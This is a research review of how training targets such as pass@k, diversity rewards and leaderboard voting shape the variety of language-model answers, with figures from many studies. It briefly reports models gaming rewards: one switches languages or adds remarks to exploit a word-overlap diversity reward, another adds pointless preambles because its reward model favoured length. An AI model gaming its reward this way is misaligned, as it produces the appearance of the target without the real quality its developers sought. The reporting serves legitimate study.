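A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because the score combines gains and losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore dispute the conclusion of Yue and colleagues (2025), who read such falls as evidence that this kind of training doesn't extend what a model can solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that training made some of them solvable, mostly in the early epochs, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable.

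Some of the new solutions were probably due to luck. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it could then succeed in a second round of attempts without any training. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment that didn't depend on tracking individual problems.

It rests on the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

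k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256 and p = 1/8, this is practically zero. Further training on a problem that the model already solves once in eight attempts can barely raise pass@256, but each update can still concentrate probability on the favoured method. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this overtraining. Over the 20 epochs, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%.

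Copies of the model were each trained only on problems with a particular number of right attempts out of eight. The copy trained on problems with no right attempts finished with a higher pass@256 than the base model on both harder tests. The more right attempts a copy's problems had, the worse it tended to do. When all eight attempts are wrong, training can only make those attempts less likely, which moves probability towards answers the model hasn't tried.

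The argument is slightly overstated, because one success in eight attempts doesn't prove that a problem is finished. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will produce at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%, so it still has some room to improve. The researchers' own training method allows for this uncertainty by weighting each problem by an estimate of how much it could still add to pass@16. The weight is 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. The method skips problems with four or more.

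The method also gives right attempts less weight than wrong ones. It was the only one of the four methods tested that kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four benchmarks. But its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Early stopping is simpler and has a similar trade-off. With a related method, stopping at five epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

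### Rewarding a group of attempts

Another approach is to train for pass@k directly. The software treats k attempts as a group and rewards the group if at least one of them is right. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn this into a reward for each attempt. If the model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the rewards are

right attempt: k/n

wrong attempt: (k/n) · [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

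C has the same meaning as in the estimate of pass@k, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a correct one. A wrong attempt therefore receives some reward when it belongs to a group that includes a correct attempt. The table shows the rewards for eight attempts and k = 4.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Difference |
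|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The difference between the two rewards drives learning. With k = 1, which is ordinary training, it would be 0.125 in every row. Pass@4 training pushes harder on problems that the model rarely solves and stops once most attempts succeed, which prevents much of the overtraining. But it still treats all correct attempts alike and does nothing specific to protect a rare correct method while the model is learning a problem.

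Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, use the same grouping but keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If R is the share of all possible groups that contain a right attempt, the advantage of a right attempt is

√((1 − R) / R)

This also approaches zero as R approaches 1. With 32 attempts and k = 8, the total push is largest when a quarter of the attempts are right, whereas in ordinary training it is largest when half are right.

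Both teams tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In Chen, Qin and colleagues' puzzle experiments, entropy settled at a low level under pass@1 training, but under pass@k training it stayed fairly high and began to rise after about 200 steps. Walder and Karkhanis also found higher entropy with larger k.

High entropy is only indirect evidence of varied answers, since a model can be uncertain about its next word and still reach the same few solutions. High entropy also isn't useful in itself. When Chen, Qin and colleagues rewarded entropy directly, a large reward wrecked the model, and smaller rewards did worse than pass@k training.

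### What it costs in pass@1

Walder and Karkhanis compared ordinary training with training for pass@8. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% / 42.6% | 20.7% / 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% / 56.8% | 48.6% / 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7% / 61.0% | 35.8% / 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4% / 72.8% | 63.6% / 79.3% |
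| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0% / 8.2% | 26.7% / 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3% / 8.0% | 29.7% / 43.1% |

On mathematics and code, pass@8 training lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. On the puzzles, it greatly improved both scores. The puzzles were hard for the models, and a model that never finds a right answer has nothing to learn from. During ordinary training, Gemma found at least one solution to 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% with the new reward.

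Developers may be able to avoid this trade-off by changing k partway through training. Walder and Karkhanis trained one model to optimise pass@8 for 1,500 steps, then switched to pass@1. It ended with higher scores than a model trained the ordinary way for every k above 1, and its pass@1 score was no lower.

Chen, Qin and colleagues also followed pass@k training with pass@1 training, on a collection of logic and language puzzles. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 was 12.9% after ordinary training, 17.9% after pass@k training and 30.8% after both stages. Much of the gain from the second stage came from cryptography puzzles, where the score rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 45.2%, 44.5% and 46.8%. The two-stage models received an extra round of training, which may account for some of their lead.

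Chen, Qin and colleagues say that pass@k training doesn't harm pass@1, but Lochab and colleagues found that it did. Across the three models they tested, average pass@1 scores were about 5 to 7 points lower than with GRPO, while pass@64 scores were 0.2 to 3.1 points higher.

Their own method did better. It penalises a model for spreading its probability unevenly over correct answers, which in effect gives less probable correct attempts a larger share of the total adjustment. If a group has three correct attempts, one of them twice as probable as each of the others, GRPO adjusts all three equally, while this method, at half strength, gives the most probable one 27% of the total and the others 37% each. Average pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO, while pass@1 fell by 2.0 points on one model and hardly changed on the other two.

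The theory behind this method concerns different ways of solving a problem, but the software uses the probability of a particular text, so it could also give extra weight to an unusual wording of a common approach. To check for this, the researchers measured what share of the equations in a correct solution did not appear in the model's other correct solutions. The average rose from 18% with GRPO to 22% with this method, so at least some of the variety was mathematical.

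### Darling: rewarding variety in open-ended answers

Pass@k has no direct equivalent for stories or advice, because there is no checker. Li and colleagues' method, Darling, multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score. A reward model scores quality, and a second model identifies which answers to the same prompt mean essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If a model writes four jokes and two of them share a punchline, those two get diversity scores of 2/3 each and the others get 1.

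The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. They used GPT-4o as the judge for AlpacaEval and for the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, both of which report win rates. NoveltyBench counts the distinct answers a model gives to the same prompt.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| With GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
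| With Darling | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| With GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| With Darling | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

GRPO raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate by 17 points while the number of distinct answers fell by more than half, a collapse that the win rate did not reflect. Darling won more often and kept the variety, so a higher win rate did not require this loss.

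Part of Darling's lead in quality in the table comes from a separate change. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise in a reward model's scores, and Darling drops this step. Dropping it from GRPO too raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval score to 52.6% and its Arena-Hard score to 68.1%, nearly matching Darling's. The modified GRPO still gave only 2.28 distinct answers, so Darling's gain in variety came from the diversity reward.

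That reward's effect depends on how it measures diversity. Li and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute, which scored an answer by the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other answers. On open-ended prompts, the AI judge rated the results about as highly as Darling's, but the number of distinct answers was only 3.59, because the model had learned to vary its wording more than its ideas.

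In mathematics, the model exploited the word-overlap reward more obviously. It often switched to another language or added remarks about the problem's difficulty, which made the wording unusual without producing a new solution. Its pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO. With a classifier that compared the meaning of solutions, pass@1 reached 26.9%, and pass@128 reached 61.0%, compared with 53.4% for GRPO.

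Even the better classifier doesn't guarantee useful variety. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for one shop for a leather wallet and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The Darling version suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but added a long explanation each time.

### Forty Shades of Blue: variety on request

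A model trained with Darling gives varied answers to everyone, including people who ask for a single fact. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that makes variety optional. During training, the model answers each prompt under six different instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", with no description of the roles. Each answer's reward increases with its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five, so a single eccentric answer can't raise the whole group's score.

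An answer gets this credit only if it passes a quality threshold, which the researchers set for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model. Further penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and formatting tricks. Without the threshold and the quality reward, the model produced the most varied answers of any version, but its accuracy under the role instructions collapsed.

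The title comes from a test in which the model had to name a shade of blue 100 times. It gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues collected, an estimate of the effective number of different answers rose from 1.8 to 4.4. Average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without role instructions, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Most of the increase came from three multiple-choice tests, while accuracy on the other four changed by about 2 points or less.

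Other results were mixed. The method added almost no variety on a task of proposing future research papers. When the model reasoned before answering, variety on NoveltyBench rose sharply, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. A version built on another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open its answers with pointless preambles because the reward model gave longer text higher scores.

*Forty Shades of Blue* also reports results from retraining Darling on Qwen3-8B. Darling raised the average distance between answers from 0.13 to about 0.2, while the new method reached 0.48. The comparison favours the new method because every model answered under numbered roles, but only the new one had trained with them.

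These variety figures all compare answers to six slightly different prompts, so they don't measure the output distribution for a single prompt. If thirty students type the same request without a role number, they get the model's standard behaviour. A company that wanted each student to get a different metaphor would have to assign the roles itself.

### Training on a metric and choosing by it

These experiments show that the training target can change how varied a model's answers are, even with the same starting model and data. They also show that training on a metric that neither rewards nor penalises variety can still lead to collapse, through the feedback between sampling and updating that Lochab and colleagues describe.

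A customer who uses pass@1 to choose between two finished models doesn't set off that feedback, because the choice changes neither model. It reduces variety only if the higher-scoring model is also the less varied one, and the experiments include examples of both outcomes. Of Chen, Zheng and colleagues' two checkpoints, a customer choosing by pass@1 would pick epoch 20 over epoch 5, gaining 0.4 points at pass@1 but losing 4.6 at pass@256. Of Li and colleagues' two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a customer choosing by AlpacaEval would pick the Darling version, which gives more than twice as many distinct answers as the other.

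Repeatedly selecting models by average score could still reduce variety. A developer who tries dozens of training recipes and keeps the one with the best average score is also optimising for that score, only more slowly. None of these studies tested that process. Its effect would depend on whether, among the recipes developers actually try, those with higher scores tend to produce less varied outputs.

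## Observation: leaderboards and deployed models

There is good evidence that deployed language models give noticeably similar answers. Their developers compete for places on public leaderboards, and there is also good evidence that at least one tuned a model to win votes. But nobody has shown that competing for votes made the models alike, because overlapping training data and other causes would produce much the same pattern.

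### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues, who found the recurring river metaphors, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts drawn from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have related meanings. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

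In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.82 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a slim iPhone case with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Another test used a temperature of 2 and a filter that discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

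These scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. Random pairs of answers from the whole pool scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but nearly all of those pairs answered different prompts, so Jiang and colleagues offer them only as a guide to the scale. Answers from 50 people to the same prompt would be a better comparison. The problem is clearer in *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), which reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between different models' stories about proverbs. The proverb fixes much of a story's meaning, so human writers might score highly too.

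Embedding similarity can also miss repetition. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected metaphors about time from a Llama model and found that the river metaphors had an average similarity of only 0.69. A threshold of 0.8 would class those answers as varied, although they all used the same image.

Counting a specific feature avoids some of these problems. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the 20,000 stories. About half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Novels are an imperfect comparison because their authors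 weren't responding to a bare request for a story, but the 11 words were similarly rare in amateur stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines character names in 44,782 stories written by 20 models in four languages. The models had to build each story around five pictures or words, so the prompts were less open than Hamilton and Mimno's. With no special instructions about names, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, the same rate as if the model chose evenly among about 14 names. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the national register.

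The models' most common names overlapped only partly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used Elias most often in all four languages, while another Google model, Gemma 3 27B, often used Tiber in English. The 7.3% figure measures repetition within each model, not similarity between models.

When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, the chance of a match fell to 1.6%, but other names, such as Hemlock, became common. The share of English names found in American birth records also fell, from 52% to 20%. A better method was to ask the model for several sets of names and reject those it had already used too often, which cut the chance of a match to 0.4%. Most of that gain came from asking for several sets, so the models could produce more varied names than they usually did.

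Both studies mainly used small or inexpensive models. Hamilton and Mimno report that larger models in the same families write similar stories, but neither study measured the strongest models of late 2026.

### Competing for votes

The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. Its paid evaluation service gives developers and other companies detailed analyses based on users' feedback, so a developer can pay to learn what voters like. By June 2026 the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

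Developers were already using the site this way before it had a paid service. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few votes.

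"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that as the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture rose from 0 to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the data would help with human voters. That objection is fair, and the experiment also didn't measure whether the trained models gave less varied answers.

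Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that it had published its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes inflates a score by only about 11 points, and that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the models collect enough votes after release. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the site's initial response ignored the incentive companies have to game the site if they can test dozens of versions and hide the weaker ones.

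Arena's estimate concerns luck, which fades with more votes. But if voters really like some of the 27 versions more than others, the best one will typically be about two standard deviations above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

As with any selection by average score, the effect on variety depends on whether more popular versions tend to be less varied. If the correlation between popularity and variety were −0.3, the winning version would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations less varied than a typical one. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Arena reports this correlation. A developer could estimate it by sampling each version many times on the same prompts.

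Llama 4 also shows how tuning for votes can change a model's style. In April 2025, Meta advertised an arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (quoted in Willison, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*). The score was slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). Testers discovered that Meta had released a different version to the public.

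In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the models' answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the customised version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The public version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

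The episode is good evidence that a model can please voters by adopting a particular style. If competitors copied that style, their models would look more alike. But each vote includes only one answer from each model, so we can't tell from the published votes whether the customised version repeated its ideas more than the public one.

Arena's main defence against such tactics is style control. As Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, it adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

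log-odds that A beats B = a − b + β · (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

Each style feature, such as length, has its own β. The fit estimates how many votes each feature tends to add and removes that advantage from the scores. This reduces the reward for long answers and bullet points, but not for popular content such as river metaphors.

In May 2026, Arena added a correction for another bias it had found, towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. It also discards surplus copies of very common prompts before calculating ratings, which removes about 10% of votes. That is sensible for ratings, but the discarded copies would be useful for checking how much a model varies its answers to the same prompt.

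### Votes between similar models

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per model is enough to predict every contest. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million arena votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024 and covering 129 models. They added a multiplier k for pairs of related models:

log-odds that A beats B = k · (a − b)

If k is above 1, the better model wins more often than the scores predict.

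| Pair of models | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | Reference |
| Different generations from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Different sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |

With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. In one real example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

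A likely explanation is that similar answers share most of the features on which voters' tastes differ. If both have the same tone and layout, a voter who dislikes them marks both down equally, and the remaining differences decide the vote. If few differences remain, the voter may declare a tie. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The 1.37 figure leaves out ties, and counting each tie as half a win for both sides lowers it to 1.19.

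The multiplier was larger for pairs of models that worded their answers similarly. In a newer set of about 136,000 votes from 2025, similar wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect, and similarity of meaning mattered less. In the older data, being from the same family still made a difference after the researchers adjusted for wording.

This study provides little evidence about homogenization. It confirms that related models write alike, but it doesn't measure whether models are becoming more alike over time or how often one model repeats itself. It also doesn't show that voters prefer typical answers, because the multiplier increases the lead of whichever model is already ahead. Correcting for the multiplier hardly changes the leaderboard, moving no model by more than 8 points, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models.

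It may still matter to developers choosing what to release. A small improvement over a model's previous version is easier to detect than an equally large improvement over an unrelated model. That could make it easier to keep refining one style than to find out whether a very different one is slightly better. Bakshi and colleagues didn't test this.

### What caused the similarity

One possible cause is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the same public web pages. Fortier and colleagues examined two open model families after each later stage of training. After the first of these stages, instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 for most of Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts. The later stages, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, raised the averages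 only modestly.

The researchers then tested base models. Given a plain sentence to complete, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, 87% of the model's metaphors were about rivers. With that opening, two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, used a thief metaphor 85% and 76% of the time, respectively. A model can therefore strongly favour one answer without preference tuning, although which answer it favours may differ between models.

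The researchers also tried to teach Llama new favourite metaphors during instruction tuning. When they added one example of Llama's existing favourite for a topic, that metaphor rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. One example comparing time to a sandwich didn't have this effect, and 48% of the answers were still about rivers. Five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough for the model to learn it, so the researchers go too far when they conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

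A preference found in a base model also didn't necessarily come from human writing. Recent pretraining data probably includes text written by earlier AI assistants, so a base model could learn the habits of models that other companies had already tuned. Fortier and colleagues didn't trace the preferences to particular texts. In a preliminary check, phrase frequency in the pretraining data did not by itself predict the favourites.

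Alternatively, a few documents may have a large effect. OLMo 3's developers published its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the lighthouse stories. Of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 common words. The share was 3% in the instruction-tuning data, 8% in the preference data and 11% in the reinforcement-learning data. The name Elias appeared 53 times per million words in these stories, but 2,428 times per million in the stories the four models wrote.

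Something must have greatly amplified the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training discourages copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves the lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this work as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents, but matching words in the training data and the output doesn't prove that one caused the other. Confirming the cause would require removing the stories and retraining the model.

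Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model, would help explain why competing models use the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause but couldn't check, because most companies keep their training data secret. A model can get many examples this way. About three quarters of OLMo 3's post-training stories, for instance, came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from data derived from it. Only 2.6% of the stories from these sources contained any of the 11 words, but they made up at least half of the 3,053 post-training stories that did. Shared phrases can also come from human writing. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o could both have learned "Elevate your iPhone" from ordinary advertisements.

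Studies disagree about which stage of tuning reduces variety. Liu, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, found that instruction tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA, all the answers given after tuning had the same meaning. This is weak evidence of harmful collapse, since most of the questions are about facts, where agreement is desirable. Fortier and colleagues found that most of the similarity was already present after instruction tuning. Their embedding scores were so high by then that they might not have shown a further loss of ideas, although measures based on shared words gave similar results.

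*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1, which share a base model but had different later training. Their preferences among 15 outcomes barely correlated (0.05). Llama's correlations with models from DeepSeek, GLM and GPT were between 0.57 and 0.60, although none of them shared its base model. This suggests that later training matters more than pretraining, at least for stated preferences. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, so its results are noisy, and its correlation with every other model was 0.26 or less.

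Evaluation metrics could make outputs more uniform through any of these causes, because developers may use test scores to decide which documents to keep, which synthetic examples to generate and which version to release. Tracing uniformity to training data therefore doesn't rule out an effect of metrics. The Llama 4 episode is the most direct evidence that competing for votes can shape a model, but it concerns length and formatting, not the range of ideas.

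Researchers can't separate these causes by observing finished models, because the causes tend to occur together. The companies that test most often on leaderboards also have large budgets for preference data and synthetic data. If the highest-ranked models were unusually similar, or if models grew more similar over time, it could be because voters rewarded the same answers, because developers used similar data, or because better models more often agree on the best answer.

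Experiments could separate the causes by changing one of them at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to compare | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text in pretraining | Text from before ChatGPT and recent text | Model size, amount of text and later training |
| A few documents | OLMo 3 with and without the 3,053 stories | All other data and training |
| Synthetic data | Human-written and AI-written example answers | Base model, prompts and answer length |
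| Preference tuning | Real ratings and randomly shuffled ratings | Base model, answers and amount of training |
| Selection by votes | Keeping the version with the highest win rate and keeping one at random | The set of versions in each round |

Each experiment would need to be run on several base models, with many answers per prompt, to measure both repetition within a model and similarity between models. Removing the lighthouse stories is probably the easiest to start with, because OLMo 3's data is public and Hamilton and Mimno have released a list of the documents. The test of selection by votes would need several rounds, each starting from the previous winner, because small losses of variety could add up.

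## Proper scoring rules and calibration in use

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the reported probabilities are the true ones. If evaluators applied such a rule to a model's output distribution, a collapsed model couldn't get the top score on any question where several answers are likely. In practice, they mostly apply these rules to a model's stated confidence in a single answer. This has improved the measurement of overconfidence and given developers a way to train against it, but a model can score well while giving everyone the same answer.

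### The log and Brier scores

Suppose a model reports a distribution P, in which P(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the actual outcome is y. The two best-known proper scores are

log score = log P(y)

Brier score = 2P(y) − Σ P(x)²

The sum is over all possible outcomes, and higher is better for both scores. Perplexity is e raised to minus the average log score per token. The Brier score rewards probability on the actual outcome and subtracts a penalty for concentration, which is largest when all the probability is on one outcome.

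The proof that the Brier score is proper takes three steps. Let Q be the true distribution.

1. Outcome y occurs with probability Q(y), so the expected score is 2 Σ Q(x)P(x) − Σ P(x)².
2. Adding and subtracting Σ Q(x)² turns this into Σ Q(x)² − Σ (P(x) − Q(x))².
3. The first sum doesn't depend on the report. The second is never negative and equals 0 only when P = Q, so the true distribution is the unique best report.

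The log score has the same property. A false report lowers its expected value by Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)), which is also 0 only when P = Q.

In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. The table gives the expected scores for four reports, with the plain probability P(y) for comparison.

| Reported probability of A | P(y) alone | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
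| 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.78 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −∞ |

Suppose the correct answer y is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If a model is scored by P(y), the probability it reported for the correct answer, its expected score is highest when it reports that A is certain. This expected score has the same formula as pass@1, with reported probabilities in place of output frequencies. The quadratic score, which is 2P(y) minus the sum of the squared reported probabilities, reverses the order. Under this rule, reporting the true probabilities gives an expected score of 0.52, while reporting certainty in A gives 0.20.

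### Scoring two sampled answers

The formulas need the model's probabilities, but an evaluator can estimate the Brier score without them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed a way to do this because their model generates several tokens at once from a vector and can't calculate the probability of a given text. They draw two independent samples and compare them with a reference, meaning the actual outcome or a piece of real text:

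- add 1 for each sample that matches the reference
- subtract 1 if the two samples match each other

The average is exactly the Brier score, because a sample matches the reference with probability P(y) and two samples match each other with probability Σ P(x)².

The total is 1 if one or both samples match the reference. If neither matches, the total is 0 when the samples differ and −1 when they are the same. The Brier score is therefore pass@2 minus the chance of giving the same wrong answer twice. In the 60/40 example, a model that answers in the right proportions scores 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52, and one that always answers A scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

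That deduction removes the distortion in pass@2. When three possible answers have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, pass@2 is highest if the model almost never gives the third answer, whereas the two-sample Brier score is highest if the model gives the answers in those proportions.

Exact matching doesn't work for long text because two essays are almost never identical to each other or to a reference essay. Nearly every comparison scores 0, whether the model is varied or collapsed. Shao and colleagues therefore score short runs of tokens. The model continues a piece of real text twice, and each run of n tokens counts as a single outcome. Their overall measure, BrierLM, is 100 times the geometric mean of the scores for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

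BrierLM was tested at many points during the training of conventional models, whose log scores can be calculated. It had a correlation of −0.966 with the usual training loss, which is the average log score with its sign reversed, so it seems to be a good substitute for perplexity. But two stories could differ in almost every four-token run and still both be about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, so BrierLM can't replace a measure of whole answers.

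One alternative is to sort whole answers into groups and count two answers as a match if they are in the same group. Suppose people's metaphors about time have the same distribution as the imaginary varied model's, with the 47 rarer metaphors at 1% each. The varied model's expected Brier score is then 0.10, the highest possible, and the collapsed model's is −0.49. These scores depend on how the answers are grouped, as does every count of distinct answers.

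Another is to use distances instead of matches. The energy score, which Shao and colleagues use for training, is

average distance between two samples − 2 × average distance from a sample to the reference

It is also strictly proper, and it gives partial credit for near misses. They don't use it to compare models because the distances depend on how a particular system represents text as vectors. An evaluator could avoid that problem by using the same embedding model for everyone, but would still have to trust the embedding to separate different ideas.

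### Calibrated but not varied

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. In the 60/40 example, a model that always answers A with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its outputs have completely collapsed to one answer. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has the right spread of answers, but it is badly calibrated if it always states 99% confidence.

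In Jang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o came close to the first case. It described a 70/30 distribution correctly but always answered A. A proper scoring rule would give its description an expected score of 0.58, the best possible, and would give pairs of its answers 0.40.

Calibration is also a weak standard on its own. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps. If a model gets 30% of questions right and reports 30% confidence every time, its calibration error is 0, although its confidence can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A proper scoring rule distinguishes this model from one that gives high confidence only to correct answers.

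### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't require models to report their confidence, which encourages them to guess when they are unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument with simple arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore, on average, an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

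"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten evaluations from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. But WildBench may still favor guessing over admitting uncertainty, because its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

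The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9. Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

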